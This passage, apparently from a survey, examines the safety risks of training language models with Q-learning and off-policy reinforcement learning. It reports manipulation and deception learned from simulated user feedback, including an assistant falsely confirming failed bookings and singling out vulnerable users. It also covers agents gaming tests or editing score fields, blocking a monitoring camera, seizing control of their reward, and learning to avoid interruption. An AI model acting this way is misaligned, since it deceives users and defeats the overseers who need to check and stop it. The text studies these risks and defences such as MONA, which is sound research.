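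The same process should also spread good traits if the reward favours them. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on realistic situations from health, science, education and other fields, and rewarded behaviour such as truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk. They wanted to find out whether this behaviour carries over to situations outside the training.

### Longer horizons and manipulation

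If a model earns reward over a longer period, it can benefit from actions that raise its reward only later, including harmful ones. Suppose an honest assistant earns a rating of 0.8 at every visit from a user. A manipulative one earns 0.6 at the first visit, while it makes the user dependent on it, and 0.9 at each later visit. The honest assistant earns more over two visits (1.6 against 1.5), but the manipulative one earns more over four (3.3 against 3.2).

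In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) extend this reasoning to sufficiently capable agents that maximise reward over a long period. They argue that such an agent would work out that it would benefit from controlling whatever produces the reward and preventing people from interfering. Safety tests could not rule out this behaviour, because the agent might recognise a test and behave well, and a test that offered a real opportunity to take control would itself be dangerous. They conclude that governments should prevent developers from building such agents.

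Aouad and colleagues cite a related 2026 result in which an agent pursuing a goal over a large space of outcomes causes a catastrophe with high probability.

A common objection to such arguments is that training selects actions that earned reward in the past and does not necessarily produce a model that pursues reward. The boat program, for example, never tried to take control of its scoring system. The KL penalty also discourages very unusual plans. These objections are stronger for today's training, in which most episodes end after one answer or task, than for a future agent that learns over months. The results on o3 weaken the first objection because they suggest that some models learn to act on beliefs about their grader.

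Q-learning might make long-term manipulation easier to learn because it can stitch together parts of different conversations. For example, an archive might contain some conversations that made users dependent without earning high ratings, and others in which users who were already dependent gave high ratings. Q-learning could combine these into a strategy that appears in no recorded conversation, so a search of the archive for manipulation might find nothing alarming. A policy-gradient method could reinforce the strategy only after the model had produced the whole sequence. This risk follows from how Q-learning works, but no experiment has tested it.

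Models trained with a method other than Q-learning have learned to manipulate users, and this did not require long-term planning. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) describes training models on ratings from simulated users in settings such as booking help and therapy-like conversations. The training used KTO, a relative of DPO that needs only good or bad labels. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. In the booking task, for example, a model learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded.

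Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. This raises the average rating, which would fall if the model also used manipulative replies on the users who dislike them. An evaluation that samples ordinary users could easily miss the problem. Extra safety training and filtering by a model judge helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

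The users were simulated, so the experiment does not show how often real people would reward such behaviour. The closest test of a Q-learning method is the charity appeal in *Planning without Search*, in which a learned critic helped GPT-4 obtain larger donations. The donor was also simulated, and the study measured donations but not the honesty of the arguments.

### MONA: a shorter horizon

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a remedy in *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". The training rewards each step only for its immediate result and for how good an overseer thinks it is for the future. Later rewards do not count towards earlier steps. In Q-learning terms, the target changes from r + γ max Q(s′, a′) to

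r + approval(s, a)

For example, suppose a model writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and receives a reward of 1 if the program passes. The program passes 60% of the time with thorough tests and always passes with trivial ones. Ordinary training therefore gives the trivial tests a value of 1 and the thorough ones 0.6. Under MONA, an overseer might rate the thorough tests 0.9 and the trivial ones 0.1, so training would not favour the trivial ones.

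Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of this task and two others. In the second, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on them from the summaries. In the third, a grid world, an agent could block the camera that monitored it. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned the multi-step trick in all three tasks, such as hiding information about the applicant in the summary, while those trained with MONA did not. The researchers built these small tasks to contain a known trick, and the language-model experiments did not test Q-learning.

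MONA gives up some of the benefits of reinforcement learning. The model will not learn a plan that looks bad to the overseer, even if the plan would have worked. The loss is especially large for Q-learning, because MONA removes the bootstrapping between steps that lets Q-learning combine old conversations. MONA also does not prevent tricks within a single step, including an answer that misleads the overseer.

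Using a learned Q-function as the overseer would restore both that ability and the problem. In the example, a critic trained on past results would rate the trivial tests higher, because programs with trivial tests had always passed. The overseer therefore has to base its approval on the step itself.

### Faults in reused text

A model that learns from old text can inherit faults that the reward does not measure. ILQL, for example, starts from a model that imitates all the recorded text and changes its probabilities only according to the Q-values. Suppose the old booking assistant falsely confirmed 20% of the bookings that had failed. If honest and false replies earn the same reward, the new model will also falsely confirm 20%. If users who don't yet know that the booking failed score the false reply 0.1 higher, the rate rises to 40% at m = 10 and to 86% at m = 32, a setting that Snell and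 colleagues used for Reddit comments.

Filtering the text may not be enough, because some traits pass from one model to another through seemingly unrelated data, which researchers call *subliminal learning*. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that when teacher models preferred red, crimson, scarlet or vermilion, their students sometimes came to prefer a related colour instead of the teacher's own. A developer who checks a new model only for the old model's exact fault could therefore miss a similar one. However, these students learned by imitation, not Q-learning, and a colour preference is harmless.

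Faults can also survive further training. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, language models learned shortcuts in four test environments, such as behaving safely only in situations that resembled tests, or changing a score field they could access. Shortcuts sometimes became more common while ordinary performance stayed the same or improved. Some spread through later training or became harder to remove. If a replay buffer contains many attempts that use shortcuts, those attempts keep influencing the model for as long as they stay in the buffer. ReVal's buffer held attempts from only five rounds, but an archive could keep them for years.

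Off-policy learning also offers a way to correct the problem. If the developers find a flaw in the reward, they can rescore the stored answers and train on them again, using the bad attempts as examples of what to avoid, whereas filtered fine-tuning could only delete them. This works only if someone notices the flaw and the stored answers include better alternatives.

No study seems to have directly tested how many faults a model trained with Q-learning inherits from its training data. Researchers could do this by planting a known fault in an archive of training data, training separate models on that archive with Q-learning, filtered fine-tuning and a policy gradient, and measuring how often each model showed the fault.

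### Inspecting the values

Learned values could help people find problems before a model acts. A developer could look for actions with a surprisingly high Q-value, or for a sudden rise in value after a reply that should not have helped. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a 2022 study of actor-critic methods, describes a more detailed approach in which the agent learns a separate value for each component of the reward.

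Suppose the booking assistant's reward combines user ratings with a penalty for false statements:

| Reply after a failed booking | Expected rating | Expected penalty | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| False confirmation | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| Honest apology | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The components show that only the penalty prevents the model from lying, so a weaker penalty or an unreliable fact checker would be dangerous. This risk is not visible in the totals, which show only that honesty is slightly better. The components add up to the correct total only if they all describe the same policy. Maximizing each one separately would mix the replies that are best for ratings with those that are best for accuracy.

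The 2022 study did not involve language models, whose learned Q-values are often inaccurate or untested. Even a correct Q-value measures only how much reward an action will bring. If the reward model overrates flattery, flattery will have a high Q-value, and the mistake can't be detected from the Q-value alone.

### Training without live users

Offline learning avoids experimenting on people with an unfinished model. A model that learns from live conversations may have to give bad medical advice or mislead a customer before it learns that this earns a low reward. On phone tasks, Digi-Q's results nearly matched or slightly exceeded those of live practice, which suggests that a model can sometimes skip live practice without losing much performance.

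Offline training moves the risk to the time of release, when the model may rely on an overestimated value that nobody has tested and real users will be the first to encounter the result. The benefit of offline training therefore depends on testing the model in a simulation or with a small group before wider use.

### Learning from interruptions

People who supervise an agent need to be able to stop it, and they do not want it to learn to avoid being stopped. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proved that Q-learning can allow interruptions without teaching the agent to avoid them.

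Suppose a coding agent can complete a task by a direct route, which is worth 1, or by a slower one, which is worth 0.7. In half of the agent's attempts at the direct route, a supervisor takes over and forces it to stop, so it earns nothing and its average return is 0.5. An agent trained with Sarsa or an ordinary policy gradient learns this average and prefers the slower route, so it has learned to avoid its supervisor. Q-learning updates its estimates using the value of the best action available at the next state, not the action the supervisor forced. An agent trained this way still values the direct route at 1 and prefers it despite the interruptions.

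Orseau and Armstrong also fixed Sarsa by having its target use the action the agent would have chosen without the interruption. ArCHer's critic already does something similar, because it averages over messages that the current model would write. KLQ would lose most of the benefit, since with λ = 0.95 its targets include most of the reward that actually followed. The condition behind ShiQ and TBRM holds for any token, regardless of who chose it, so in theory these methods could also be unaffected by interruptions.

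The proof requires finitely many states, a table of Q-values, and enough uninterrupted experience for the agent to keep trying every action in every state. The interruption must also count as a forced action. If the software records it as the end of the episode with a reward of 0, that 0 becomes the target, and Q-learning learns to avoid interruptions just as Sarsa does. For a language model, the benefit could therefore depend on how engineers record a cancelled task.

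The result concerns only what an agent learns from being interrupted. It assumes that interruptions always work and does not cover an agent that understands in advance what being stopped would mean. A language model is trained on text about people shutting down machines before its reinforcement learning begins, so it could reason about an interruption it has never experienced. No published experiment has tested whether language models trained with Q-learning are easier to interrupt than other language models.
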